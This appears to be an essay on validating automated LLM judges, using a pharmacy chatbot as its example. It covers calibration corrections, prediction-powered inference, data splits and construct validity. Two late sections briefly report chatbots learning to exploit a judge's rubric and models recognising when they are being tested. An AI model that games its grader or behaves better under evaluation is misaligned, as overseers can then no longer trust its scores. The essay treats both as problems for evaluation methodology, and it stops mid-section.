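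Redpine, a Swedish company, offers a service that lets AI models search scientific papers. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested whether the service improves a model's answers to 179 biomedical questions. Each question came with two to four claims that a good answer should make, such as that stroke risk rises with frailty. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether an answer stated each claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. By its count, the answers contained 80.1% of the required claims when the model could use both Redpine and web search, and 70.2% with web search alone.

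Three biomedical experts then labelled a sample of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. The judge did well in the usual comparisons, matching the expert majority on 90% of the 144 claims that had one. Its average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. In the alternative annotator test, it won against all three experts.

Before collecting any labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call the judge adequate only if the experts agreed well enough with each other. They required an alpha of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim, and at least 0.667 on the three-way label. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so Dorm and Vesterbacka gave no verdict on the judge. They point out that a divided panel makes the test easier to pass, and they treat the judge's results as agreement with a noisy panel, not as evidence that the judge is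 better than the experts.

Krippendorff set these limits for a different purpose, and they are arguably too strict here. But a company that fixes its limits in advance can't pick convenient ones after seeing the results. If alpha falls below the limits, this panel can't establish whether the judge is good or bad. Alpha ranged from 0.75 on sepsis questions to 0.20 on immunology questions (based on only 16 claims), so a judge might be easier to validate in one specialty than in another.

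Both authors work at Redpine and were evaluating their employer's product. The judge had given that product a 10-point lead, so they had a reason to declare the judge adequate, which makes their decision not to more credible. Their other choices deserve more caution. The abstract gives the 80.1% and 70.2% without mentioning the missing verdict. All the questions came from papers in Redpine's own collection, and 74 of the 179 papers were behind a paywall, which puts web search at a disadvantage. Redpine has also withheld the experts' individual labels, so outsiders can't recalculate the agreement.

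### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the company knows how often it makes them. Say the judge accepts 80% of a chatbot's responses. If it rejects some good responses and accepts some bad ones, the share pharmacists would accept could be higher or lower.

Let $\theta$ be the share that pharmacists would accept, $q_1$ the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of bad responses that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

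$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated judges. They call $q_1$ sensitivity and $q_0$ specificity, because they count a good response as the positive result. (When the aim is to catch bad responses, the two names swap places.)

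With a pass rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85,

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.65}{0.75} \approx 87\%$$

The raw score was about 7 points too low. The same judge would score a bad chatbot too high. If pharmacists would accept only 30% of the responses, the judge would accept $0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 37.5\%$. For this judge, the raw score is right only when the true rate is 60%, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections then cancel out.

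To estimate the judge's error rates, the company needs a calibration set, which is a sample of responses labelled by both the pharmacists and the judge. The sample should exclude any responses used to write or tune the judge's instructions, because the judge may make fewer errors on those than on new responses. The correction treats the pharmacists' labels as correct, so it adjusts for the judge's errors but not the pharmacists'.

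The error rates are themselves estimates, and the uncertainty in them carries over to the result. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge labels, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad responses in the calibration set. Say the judge labels 10,000 responses and the calibration set has 200, of which 173 are good and 27 are bad. The 95% interval around 87% is then about 5.8 points either way.

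But the company already has pharmacists' labels for 200 responses. If it ignores the judge and calculates the share the pharmacists accepted, the interval is about 4.7 points either way. The estimate that uses the judge's 10,000 labels is less certain than that.

Lee and colleagues work out when this correction gives a more precise score than expert labels alone. If the judge recognises good and bad responses equally well, it must be right at least 85% of the time when half of the responses are good, which is the most favourable case, and about 91% of the time when 87% are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. In both cases, they assume an unlimited supply of responses for the judge to label.

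### Can one calibration set serve several chatbots?

Labelling a new calibration set for every chatbot is expensive. The correction seems to avoid this expense, because it uses only the judge's error rates. If these stay the same from one chatbot to the next, the company can measure them once and use them for all of its chatbots.

However, a judge may be easier to fool with one chatbot's bad responses than with another's. Imagine a judge that accepts 90% of good responses from both of two chatbots. It rejects 85% of the first chatbot's bad responses but only 45% of the second's, which are more fluent. Pharmacists would accept 80% of the first chatbot's responses and 75% of the second's. If the company corrects both scores with the error rates from the first chatbot, it gets:

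| | True rate | Judge's raw pass rate | Corrected with the first chatbot's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Second chatbot | 75% | 81% | 88% |

The worse chatbot already had the higher raw score, and the correction increases its lead from 6 points to 8. The correction divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J, so it enlarges any difference in the raw scores, including a false one. Youden's J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad responses at the same rate.

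Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, its raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correction with a shared calibration set widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the same correction gave a gap of 21.8 points, also in Qwen's favor. Both intervals exclude zero, so either result would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was more accurate.

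Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between the models, with an interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, the company shouldn't use the same calibration set for both models.

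Sharing a correction between models can still mislead when the interval for their difference in J includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and that interval included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and again both intervals excluded zero. Separate calibration sets avoided this false certainty, but with them the same formula produced intervals about 100 points wide on the biology questions. When J is close to zero, the judge's labels contain almost no information about which answers are right, and no correction can supply that information.

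These results cover only two subjects from one exam-style benchmark, with relatively small models, so they don't show how often sharing goes wrong. But they do show that a company shouldn't assume sharing is safe, especially when it compares a new chatbot with an old one whose bad responses were easier to spot.

### How many expert labels can a judge save?

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few expert labels with many labels from a judge. It starts from the score the experts gave and adjusts it for how the labelled sample differs from the rest, as measured by the judge. A refined version, PPI++, uses the formula

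$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of calibration responses that the experts accept, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same responses that the judge accepts, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share that it accepts in the large set. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge counts. The original method always uses 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that makes the result most precise.

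The judge accepted 136 of the 170 responses the pharmacists accepted and rejected 24 of the 30 they rejected, so its pass rate on these 200 responses is 71%, compared with the pharmacists' 85%. If it accepts 73% of 10,000 further responses, the labelled sample was probably slightly worse than average, and the estimate of the pharmacists' pass rate should rise. Giving the judge's two-point difference full weight ($\lambda = 1$) makes the estimate $85 + (73 - 71) = 87\%$. The best weight for this judge is about 0.37, which gives 85.7%.

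The methods differ considerably in how much they get out of the same labels. The table shows how many ordinary pharmacist labels would give an equally precise result, if the judge can label as many further responses as the company likes:

| What the company does with 200 labels | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|
| Ignores the judge | 200 |
| Corrects the judge's pass rate for its error rates | 57 |
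| Uses prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ | 141 |
| Uses PPI++ with $\lambda = 0.37$ | 257 |

PPI++ is the only method that does better than ignoring the judge, and even an unlimited number of free labels from the judge helps only as much as 57 more labels from pharmacists. This judge matches the pharmacists on 80% of responses, which would count as respectable in many papers.

The saving depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's labels and the experts'. With the best weight, $m$ expert labels are worth

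$$\frac{m}{1 - r^2}$$

so the judge can double their value only if $r^2$ is at least 0.5, or $r$ about 0.71. For this judge, $r$ is 0.47.

There is a further limit when the judge is no more accurate than the chatbot. Let 10% of a chatbot's responses be bad, and let the judge also be wrong on 10% of responses. If all of its mistakes are missed bad responses, it accepts everything, and its labels are worthless. The best case is that it catches every bad response and wrongly rejects the same number of good ones. Then $r^2$ is 0.44, and 100 expert labels are worth 180. With an equal error rate $b$ below one half for both systems, the best possible value is

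$$r^2 = \frac{1-2b}{2(1-b)}$$

This is always less than one half, so such a judge can never halve the number of expert labels needed. A judge with half as many errors as this chatbot could reduce that number by a factor of up to 2.7. The reduction is smallest for the best chatbots, because it's hard to find a judge more accurate than they are.

PPI++ usually needs a separate calibration set for each chatbot, but a poor judge affects it much less, because a low J leads to a low $\lambda$ and the estimate then relies more on the expert labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only method that ranked the better model first, although it estimated the lead at about 14 or 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

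The calibration responses must also be a random sample of the responses the company wants to score, or the company must weight them to compensate. Otherwise, prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate even when the error-rate correction gives the right one. For example, the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, accepts 80% of responses from the chatbot whose true approval rate is 87%. If the company deliberately fills half of its calibration set with bad responses, the pharmacists accept 50% of that set and the judge accepts 52.5%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $50 + (80 - 52.5) = 77.5\%$. The error-rate correction still gives 87% because it calculates the two error rates separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

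Dorm and Vesterbacka used prediction-powered inference to check Redpine's 10-point lead against the expert labels. They estimated a lead of 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval is so wide because the labelled questions, a random sample labelled by all three experts plus some extra ones, included only two of the 88 questions (out of 179) on which the judge had found no difference between the two versions. Two questions are too few to show whether the judge missed differences there. The expert labels suggest that Redpine helps, but the size of the advertised gain still depends on a judge that its evaluators declined to certify.

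### Agreement between models

Checking one automated judge against another costs less than collecting expert labels, but a label may not be trustworthy just because two models from different companies agree on it.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared language-model judges with human labellers. They used four labels, ranging from "answered" to "not addressed", to rate whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions based on the earlier literature. Five language models, a commissioned team of professional annotators, and Mao, who isn't an expert in the field, independently labelled the same 90 questions.

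The two most recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions and had a kappa of 0.60. Mao and the professional team had a kappa of 0.17. Each model had a kappa of 0.21 with the team and 0.02 with Mao. Validating one model against the other would have given a kappa about three times as high as validating either against the team.

Models can agree because they favor or avoid the same labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, but both almost never chose "answered", so they effectively used little more than two of the four labels. This doesn't explain the kappa of 0.60 between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both used all four. Those two may have learned similar standards from similar training data.

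The humans seem to have had something in common that the two models lacked. If the models had been right and the humans careless, both humans should have agreed with the models more than with each other. The professional team did, barely (0.21 compared with 0.17), but Mao agreed with the team more than with either model. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of humans and 90 questions, and neither human was an established astronomer.

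The Redpine evaluation shows a similar gap with actual experts. A second automated judge gave the same verdict as Claude Sonnet 5 on 87% to 90% of the claims. On the three-way label, the two judges had an alpha of at least 0.70, while the experts reached 0.49. If Redpine had certified its judge by comparing it with the second one, the judge would have cleared the minimum of 0.667 that the experts missed.

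Mao concludes that the labels were the problem, because careful readers couldn't apply them consistently. Mao recommends measuring how well humans agree with each other before scoring any judge against them. If their agreement is too low, a company would do better to rewrite the rubric, with conditions that people can verify and fewer labels, than to try another judge.

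## Do the held-out queries represent real use?

Holding out queries makes a test fair, but the company mainly wants to know how the AI will do on the queries patients send next month. How well the score predicts that depends on how those queries differ from the test queries and how often the company has already used the test.

### What can be held out?

The usual method is to set aside some of the queries at random. The test queries then come from the same users, topics and months as the rest, so a good score is only evidence that the system will do well on similar queries. To test whether it will also do well on different ones, the company has to hold out a whole group, such as every query from one topic or month.

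| What the company holds out | What the test covers | A failure that a random split could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | More queries from the same source | Any change in the source |
| Whole topics | Topics that nobody considered during development | A rubric written for storage and dosage has no rule about pregnancy |
| Later dates | Queries and facts that appeared after development | A new drug interaction makes an old answer wrong |
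| Other models' responses | Faults and styles that are new to the judge | A new chatbot makes its mistakes more fluently |
| Other experts | Experts whose labels played no part in development | The judge has learned one pharmacist's personal standard |

Holding out queries from later dates most closely imitates a product launch, because topics, users and facts can all change at once. For the same reason, you can't tell from a drop in the score what caused it.

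One can measure how much a random split inflates a system's score by comparing it with the score on the same items when the training data come from other sources. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) does this for ratings of counselling sessions from three collections. In one setting, the system learns from two collections and predicts the ratings in the third. In the other, it learns from a random four fifths of the third collection and predicts the rest. Any difference between the scores must come from the training data, because the test sessions are the same.

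### Will other experts agree?

If a company uses the same pharmacists to help tune a judge and to test it, the judge may do well by learning their habits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model fits their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what matters.

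When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tested whether reward models, which predict the response a person will prefer, also work for people whose rankings they weren't trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whose rankings of responses were used to train reward models. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for every group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of preferences among contractors in their training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) among those in the held-out group.

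The models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing, which would get 50%. This is reassuring, but the held-out contractors had passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room as the others. They were also not domain experts. Pharmacists from another hospital or country could differ much more from the original panel.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found a case where the conclusion depends on how the data are split. They trained a language model to predict how individual people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. On new texts from annotators in the training data, the model did better when it also received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, and much better when it received an ID number. On new annotators, neither kind of information made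 a noticeable difference.

An ID number can't help a model predict how a new annotator will label a text, but age and education could. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these details helped mainly with annotators whose combination of them was unique, so they worked like an ID number. Someone who tested the model only on new texts, and not on new annotators, might have concluded that it had learned how groups of people differ. A company that tells its AI judge to grade "as a senior hospital pharmacist" could make a similar mistake if its data include only one such pharmacist.

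A result can also depend on which expert serves as the reference. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and four automated judges labelled the same 50 answers. The stricter clinician considered 52% appropriate, and the judges' figures were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The evidence that the judges were too lenient was weaker with the more lenient clinician as the reference.

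Most studies have too few experts for such checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies of automated judges in healthcare used no human experts to validate the judge, and another 21 used one to four. A study with more people can hold some of them out entirely. *PEBS* (2026) modeled the preferences of 1,391 members of the public and held out 278 of them. Its reward model picked the preferred response in 64% of the held-out people's comparisons.

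### How a held-out set stops being held out

One patient asks "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and another asks "I'm on warfarin, is ibuprofen OK?" If the company tunes its judge on one of these near-duplicates and tests it on the other, the test question is hardly new. Suppose 30% of the test queries have a near-duplicate in the tuning data, and the judge is right on 95% of those and 75% of the rest. Its overall score is 81%, which overstates its 75% accuracy on new questions.

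OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. This catches copies of a template but would miss the two questions about warfarin. A search for prompts with similar meanings would find them, though someone would then have to decide how similar prompts can be before they count as duplicates.

If a patient asks six questions in a conversation, a random split may put four in the tuning set and two in the test set. The judge is then tested on a patient whose medicines and worries were in its tuning data. The company should put each conversation, or preferably each patient, entirely in one set. OpenAI split its InstructGPT prompts by user for this reason and kept at most 200 from any one user.

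Developers often include a few labelled examples in a judge's prompt. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tests judges of regulatory compliance. Adding five examples per criterion raised agreement for three of four small models, by 5.1 to 11.8 percentage points. Such a gain means little if the examples are also in the test, because the judge can copy their labels.

*Repeated revision.* A developer reads the responses on which the judge and the pharmacists differ, edits the rubric or the judge's prompt, and runs the same test again. The developer keeps the edits that raise the score, and some of them raise it by luck, even if each edit is sensible and the judge never sees a label.

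### Twenty prompts and one winner

Suppose the company writes 20 equally good versions of the judge's prompt, each of which would match the pharmacists on exactly 80% of responses in the long run. The company tries all of them on the same 100 responses and reports the best score.

With 100 responses, each score varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 4 \text{ points}$$

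If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will average about 87%. In about 40% of such searches, the best score's ordinary 95% interval will lie entirely above 80%, because the interval formula is valid only when the company tries a single prompt.

In practice, the versions run on the same model and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would average about 85%. A larger test also helps, since with 1,000 responses and independent scores, the winner would average about 82%.

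The most reliable remedy is to test the winner once on responses not used in the search. Its expected score is then 80% again. This requires a second set of expert labels, and a third if the company dislikes the result and returns to editing.

The software library *evalci* (2026) compares every pair of systems and adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, so under the library's Holm option, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/190 \approx 0.0003$. This correction would usually stop the company from claiming that its winner beats the other prompts, but the winner's 87% would still be too high.

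It also helps to decide in advance how to choose a model. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) tested four language models that labelled conversations for features such as advice and open questions. The researchers froze the prompt and decided beforehand that, for each feature, they would use the cheapest model that was at least as reliable as the human annotators. This rule leaves less to luck than picking the model with the highest score. The published agreement figures are probably still slightly too high, because they come from the same items the researchers used to choose the models.

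### Ten criteria on one response

A test can also contain less information than it seems to, because one long, confusing response can mislead a judge on several criteria at once. Suppose a judge applies ten criteria to each of 100 responses and matches the pharmacists on 800 of the 1,000 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be 80% plus or minus 2.5 points, but it is wider if errors cluster within responses.

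A clustered standard error allows for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that is essentially

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of verdicts, $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the judge matched the pharmacists on criterion $i$ of response $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar s$ is the average. The inner sum measures how far each response is above or below average as a whole.

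Say the judge matches the pharmacists on all ten criteria for 60 responses and on only five for the other 40. The average is eight matches, so 60 responses are two above it and 40 are three below:

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{60 \times 2^2 + 40 \times 3^2}}{1000} \approx 0.0245$$

The interval is now plus or minus 4.8 points, almost twice as wide. The 1,000 verdicts are worth about 267 independent ones.

A shortcut from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in its account of clustered tests, is the design effect:

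$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Here $\bar n$ is the average number of verdicts per response and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same response. In the example, the design effect is 3.75 and $\rho$ is about 0.31.

The effect can be large when there are few clusters. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) found that an automated judge agreed with three experts on 80.1% of 6,075 pairs of verdicts, but the pairs all come from 108 responses to 12 patient cases. Treating the pairs as independent would give an interval of plus or minus one percentage point. If verdicts on the same case had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be about 26 and the interval would be roughly plus or minus five points.

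The study presents the 80.1% as a description, not an estimate for cancer care in general. This is wise, especially because the researchers picked the 12 cases deliberately, and no interval can show how well hand-picked cases represent other patients.

Even the clustered formula is unreliable with so few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and reports that, with 11 to 20, significance tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also reports failures of these intervals on small clustered evaluations, and suggests a Bayesian model of the clusters as one alternative. For a pharmacy chatbot, labelling more responses on fewer criteria would often be simpler.

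### Rare and risky queries

Suppose 1% of patients' queries are risky, such as a question from someone who has taken an overdose. A random sample of 200 queries contains two of them on average, but it contains none 13% of the time, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, and exactly one 27% of the time. If the chatbot mishandles one risky query in five, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains no such failures. Even a chatbot that mishandled every risky query would lose only about one percentage point of alignment accuracy.

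To find 100 risky queries at random, the company would have to go through about 10,000. It makes more sense to collect 100 risky queries on purpose and report a separate score for them. If the pharmacists accept 92% of responses to ordinary queries and 60% of responses to risky ones, the overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.92 + 0.01 \times 0.60 \approx 91.7\%$$

which looks fine. With a million queries a month, the company would be giving about 4,000 unacceptable answers to people at risk.

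Collecting risky queries on purpose requires recognising them, and a keyword search for "overdose" will miss the patient who asks whether it matters that she took her tablets twice. The separate score then covers only the risks that are easy to spot. Pharmacists could estimate how many risky queries the search misses by reading a random sample of the ones it excluded.

Public benchmarks can have similar gaps. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for test items relevant to a particular use. The tool found far fewer relevant items for programming in Go than for programming in Python. A high programming score may therefore depend mostly on Python.

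Question format matters too. When Diddee and colleagues ranked models on questions about Hinduism, the top models on a multiple-choice test could drop almost to the bottom on items that asked for the best ending to a text. A chatbot's score on multiple-choice pharmacy questions may likewise poorly predict the quality of its replies to patients.

### Written queries and real ones

Before launch, a company has no real queries, so its staff or a language model must write some. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that such prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative. A real patient may call their pills "the little white ones", whereas an invented patient usually names the drug, spells it correctly and asks one question.

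InstructGPT's developers compared public test collections with the prompts people had sent them. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of users' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to that of a model trained on one large public collection 78% of the time, but InstructGPT had an advantage because it was trained on prompts like those in the test. The users' prompts also covered only part of real use, since they came from OpenAI's trial interface and not from customers' finished products.

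Logged queries also come only from people who already use the chatbot, and they reflect what those people have learned it can do. Once the chatbot answers questions about children's medicines well, parents will ask it more of them. Written queries are still useful for situations that are rare or haven't happened yet, so a company probably needs both kinds, scored separately.

Many tests also use single questions rather than the conversations patients have. If 2% of a chatbot's responses are unacceptable and mistakes are independent, the probability that a conversation with 20 responses contains at least one unacceptable response is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$. Mistakes are probably not independent, because a chatbot that misunderstands the dose in its second reply may build on that error in the next ten.

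Replaying logged conversations only partly reproduces real use. The earlier replies in the log came from the old chatbot, and the patient's last question reacted to them. A new chatbot that answers only that question never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Pharmacists could instead label whole conversations between patients and the new chatbot, which would be a better test but would cost much more per item.

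### Judges and newer models

An automated judge can become less accurate when a company updates its chatbot. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. They trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and others on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones.

On mathematics questions, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points.

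Unfamiliarity seems to explain part of the decline, because nearly all the judges trained on the stronger models' answers also did worse on the weaker models' answers than on the kind they had learned from. The drop was smaller in this direction, so part of the original decline may also be because good models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot.

Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training. A company that splits answers to the same question between the training and test sets will get a score that is too high.

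Singh and colleagues used questions with known answers and relatively small models, so the drops may differ in size for large judges that grade medical advice. Such drops still matter because, as Fiedler shows, even moderate differences in a judge's error rates between models can distort a comparison that relies on one calibration set. Fiedler notes that existing guidance recommends rerunning an evaluation on human-labelled data when the judge changes. A company should also collect new labels when the chatbot changes.

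### When a chatbot learns to please the judge

The problem is worse if the company uses the judge to train the chatbot. Suppose the judge gives too much credit to responses that end with "ask your doctor". Before training, few responses end this way, so the judge still matches the pharmacists on most items. Training rewards the phrase, and soon nearly all responses end with it. The judge's pass rate rises while the pharmacists' approval rate stays the same or falls, and the judge's error rates measured on the original calibration set no longer apply.

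*Autorubric* (2026) gives a modest example. Researchers trained a model using Gemini 3 Flash to score its responses against a rubric. The scores rose for the first three passes through the training data and then declined. On 81 validation prompts, Gemini rated 21 responses perfect before training and 30 after. When GPT-5.4-mini scored new responses to the same prompts, the number of perfect responses rose only from 25 to 26.

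The two judges scored different samples of responses, so part of the gap may be due to chance. *Autorubric* acknowledges that it can't isolate the judge's effect. GPT-5.4-mini's average score also rose slightly, from 0.772 to 0.795, so the model may have improved somewhat. A company that saw only the increase from 21 to 30 would probably expect a larger improvement.

The judge that matches experts most often is also not necessarily the best one for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer rating scales often led to better trained models without consistently making the judge more accurate. A coarse judge may give two responses the same grade when one is slightly better, and the model then can't learn from the difference. The company should not choose a training judge by match rate alone. To evaluate the trained model, it needs new labels from pharmacists,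 or at least a second judge that wasn't used in training.

### When the chatbot recognises a test

A tidy list of 200 pharmacy questions may not closely resemble a normal day's queries, and some models can detect the difference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applied a detector to records of GPT-5.2 at work. The detector classified at least 98.9% of the records in each traditional test category as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

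Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. One of the traditional tests was AIME, a mathematics competition, and a model that recognises a competition problem still has to solve it. Recognition is a more serious concern in alignment tests, and OpenAI states that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced results. If a chatbot is more careful when it detects a test, its score will be too high. It is unclear how much this affects ordinary questions about medicines.

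The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes tasks that make a model suspect a test from environments that do, such as an artificial set of files. If real users bring the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, and the test can still be representative. Clues that exist only in the test environment are more of a problem. To separate the two causes, the institute used records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

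The GPT-5.2 study also tried simulated deployments, which imitate real traffic. On all three measures of test awareness, the rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. A company with its own logs could build such a test. Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll investigated whether public chat data could be used instead.

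## How can one test whether the score measures alignment?

Suppose the pharmacists accept 85% of the chatbot's responses and would accept about the same share on next month's queries. The company wants to announce that its chatbot is aligned with pharmacists' judgment, or simply that it is aligned. To find out whether the 85% supports either statement, the company needs evidence about what the score measures, which more labels of the same kind won't provide.

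### Validity as an argument

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that one can check whether an aptitude test predicts job performance by correlating people's scores with an independent measure of their performance. Nobody has an independent measure of anxiety or intelligence, so they proposed to define such a construct by its relations to other things, which they called a nomological network. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious people sleep badly and that anxiety has little to do with vocabulary. If scores on an anxiety test don't follow these predictions, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

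In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that researchers validate the interpretation of a score, not the test itself. An 85% agreement score might be good evidence that pharmacists rarely object to a chatbot's responses but poor evidence that patients can safely use the chatbot unsupervised.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned this into a procedure. One writes down every step from the score to the conclusion and looks for evidence on the weakest steps. For the pharmacy chatbot, the steps could be:

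1. *Scoring.* Each label applies the rubric correctly.
2. *Generalisation.* Other pharmacists and other queries of the same kind would give about the same rate.
3. *Extrapolation.* Responses that pharmacists accept on a screen help patients take their medicines safely.
4. *Decision.* A chatbot with this rate is good enough to release.

Kappa, confidence intervals and held-out queries provide evidence about scoring and generalisation, but almost none about whether patients are better off. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes a similar scheme for text analysis, in which agreement with human annotators is only one of three kinds of evidence, alongside the theory behind the measure and the properties of the model and its output.

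Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for abilities such as reasoning, because Kane's doesn't explain what the construct means. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot will probably find Kane's list more useful, but it still has to define alignment first. Freiesleben also discusses the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a score is valid only if a real property causes it. On that view, the company would need to know why the chatbot gives acceptable responses, which labels can't show.

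### What AI researchers have made of it

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computer science. One of its examples is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted future costs instead, so it could have chosen the wrong people even if its predictions were perfect. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected.

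Developers can easily miss the gap between needs and costs when they go straight from a vague idea to a number. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) recommends distinguishing four levels. For the chatbot, the background concept is alignment. The systematized concept is a precise version of it, such as "advice that meets professional standards and respects what the patient wants". The instrument consists of the queries, the rubric and the pharmacists, and the measurements are the individual labels. Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level. If this company skips it, nobody can tell whether a rubric that doesn't mention patients' wishes omits them by mistake or on purpose.

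Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that a measurement is meant to support. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), their framework links measurements to particular claims and allows for different people making the measurement and the claims based on it. If a marketing department shortens "accepted by pharmacists" to "safe", it makes a stronger claim, which needs more evidence.

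Evidence of construct validity is often missing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% offered such evidence, even though a designer's suggestion that the test better captured what users want could count. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are rough, because two reviewers who coded the same article had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52. Psychologists haven't necessarily done better. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice.

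### Four tests for the pharmacy chatbot

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. Four of them translate readily into tests that the chatbot's score could fail:

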